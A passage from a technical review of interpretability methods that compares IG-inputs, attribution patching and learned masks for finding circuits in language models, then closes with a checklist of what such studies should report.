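| h₂ and h₃ | 0.7 |
| h₃ and h₄ | 1.4 |

Each individual score is correct, but choosing units by these scores gives the wrong circuit at both sizes. The researcher has to replace both units of the top pair to find the mistake. Replacing only one would not reveal it, since h₂ and h₃ together give less than h₁ and h₂.

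As a first check, the researcher can compare the sum of the units' individual effects with the effect of patching the whole set. Here the effects of h₁ and h₂ add up to 2, but patching both lowers the output by only 1. A large gap means that the units interact, so the researcher should compare the top-scoring set with one chosen jointly, for instance by a learned mask.

Joint selection is a useful alternative, but it isn't always better. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, learned masks matched 37% of the model's answers on the Python documentation task, compared with 35% for IG-inputs. The masks did worse than IG-inputs on the indirect-object task (86% against 98%) and on a task about acronyms (33% against 83%). Mask training stopped after at most 300 updates, so longer runs might have done better.

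Self-repair calls for a different test. Elimadi removes likely substitutes first and then checks whether components with low scores have become necessary.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmark results still have some value despite these problems, mainly because some differences between methods are large and recur under quite different conditions. Private test sets and random rankings also guard against some errors.

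The ranking of IG-inputs above attribution patching held up in two different evaluations. On MIB, IG-inputs had the higher CPR in all 11 cases. Geng and colleagues used other tasks and counted matching answers instead of measuring logit differences, and IG-inputs did better on 13 of their 14 tasks. If the two methods were equally good and the tasks independent, IG-inputs would win at least 13 of 14 about once in 1,100 attempts. Some of the gaps were large. In one InterpBench model, circuits from IG-inputs matched 100% of the answers and circuits from attribution patching matched 26%. The one exception was the acronym task, where attribution patching led by 84% to 83%.

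The misranked pairs compare circuits from the same method, which often differ by only a few answers. A score that often orders such pairs wrongly can still order two methods correctly when averaged over 30 runs and many tasks.

Random controls can also show when a test is faulty. On two tasks where Pythia-160M has to choose a larger number, Zhang and colleagues got scores above 1.5 or below −0.5 on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1. The random ranking's scores varied just as widely, so the test was at fault. They attribute the problem to a very small difference between the model's scores on the original and counterfactual prompts.

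Repeating a result does not remove an error that every test shares. MIB and the study by Geng and colleagues both judge circuits by ablation. Their agreement is strong evidence that IG-inputs finds circuits that work better than those from attribution patching, but much weaker evidence that either method recovers the mechanism.

### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a reporting checklist for scores on inputs. Scores for internal components need a similar list:

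- **Exact formula.** A name is not enough. Seth and colleagues print a formula for IG-inputs that interpolates the activations at the receiving component, whereas the original method interpolates the prompts. The report should also state the output score, the direction of the subtraction and whether the ranking uses absolute values.
- **Baseline.** Say whether it is zero, a mean or a counterfactual prompt, and give an example of a prompt pair.
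- **Path.** Say what moves (the input, one layer or all components at once) and which end is the original.
- **Step count.** Include where each step takes its gradient, and whether doubling the number of steps changes the ranking.
- **Component type.** State whether the scores belong to heads, whole MLP layers, neurons, learned features or edges, and how the study counts the size of a circuit.
- **Ablation.** Give the replacement values used to test the circuit, even if they are the same as the baseline, and the result under at least one alternative.
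- **Seeds and samples.** Report the number of prompts and runs, the spread of the scores, and how far circuits from different samples overlap.
- **A rival method.** Run at least one other method on the same prompts, components and circuit sizes, along with a random ranking, and list the top components on which the methods disagree.
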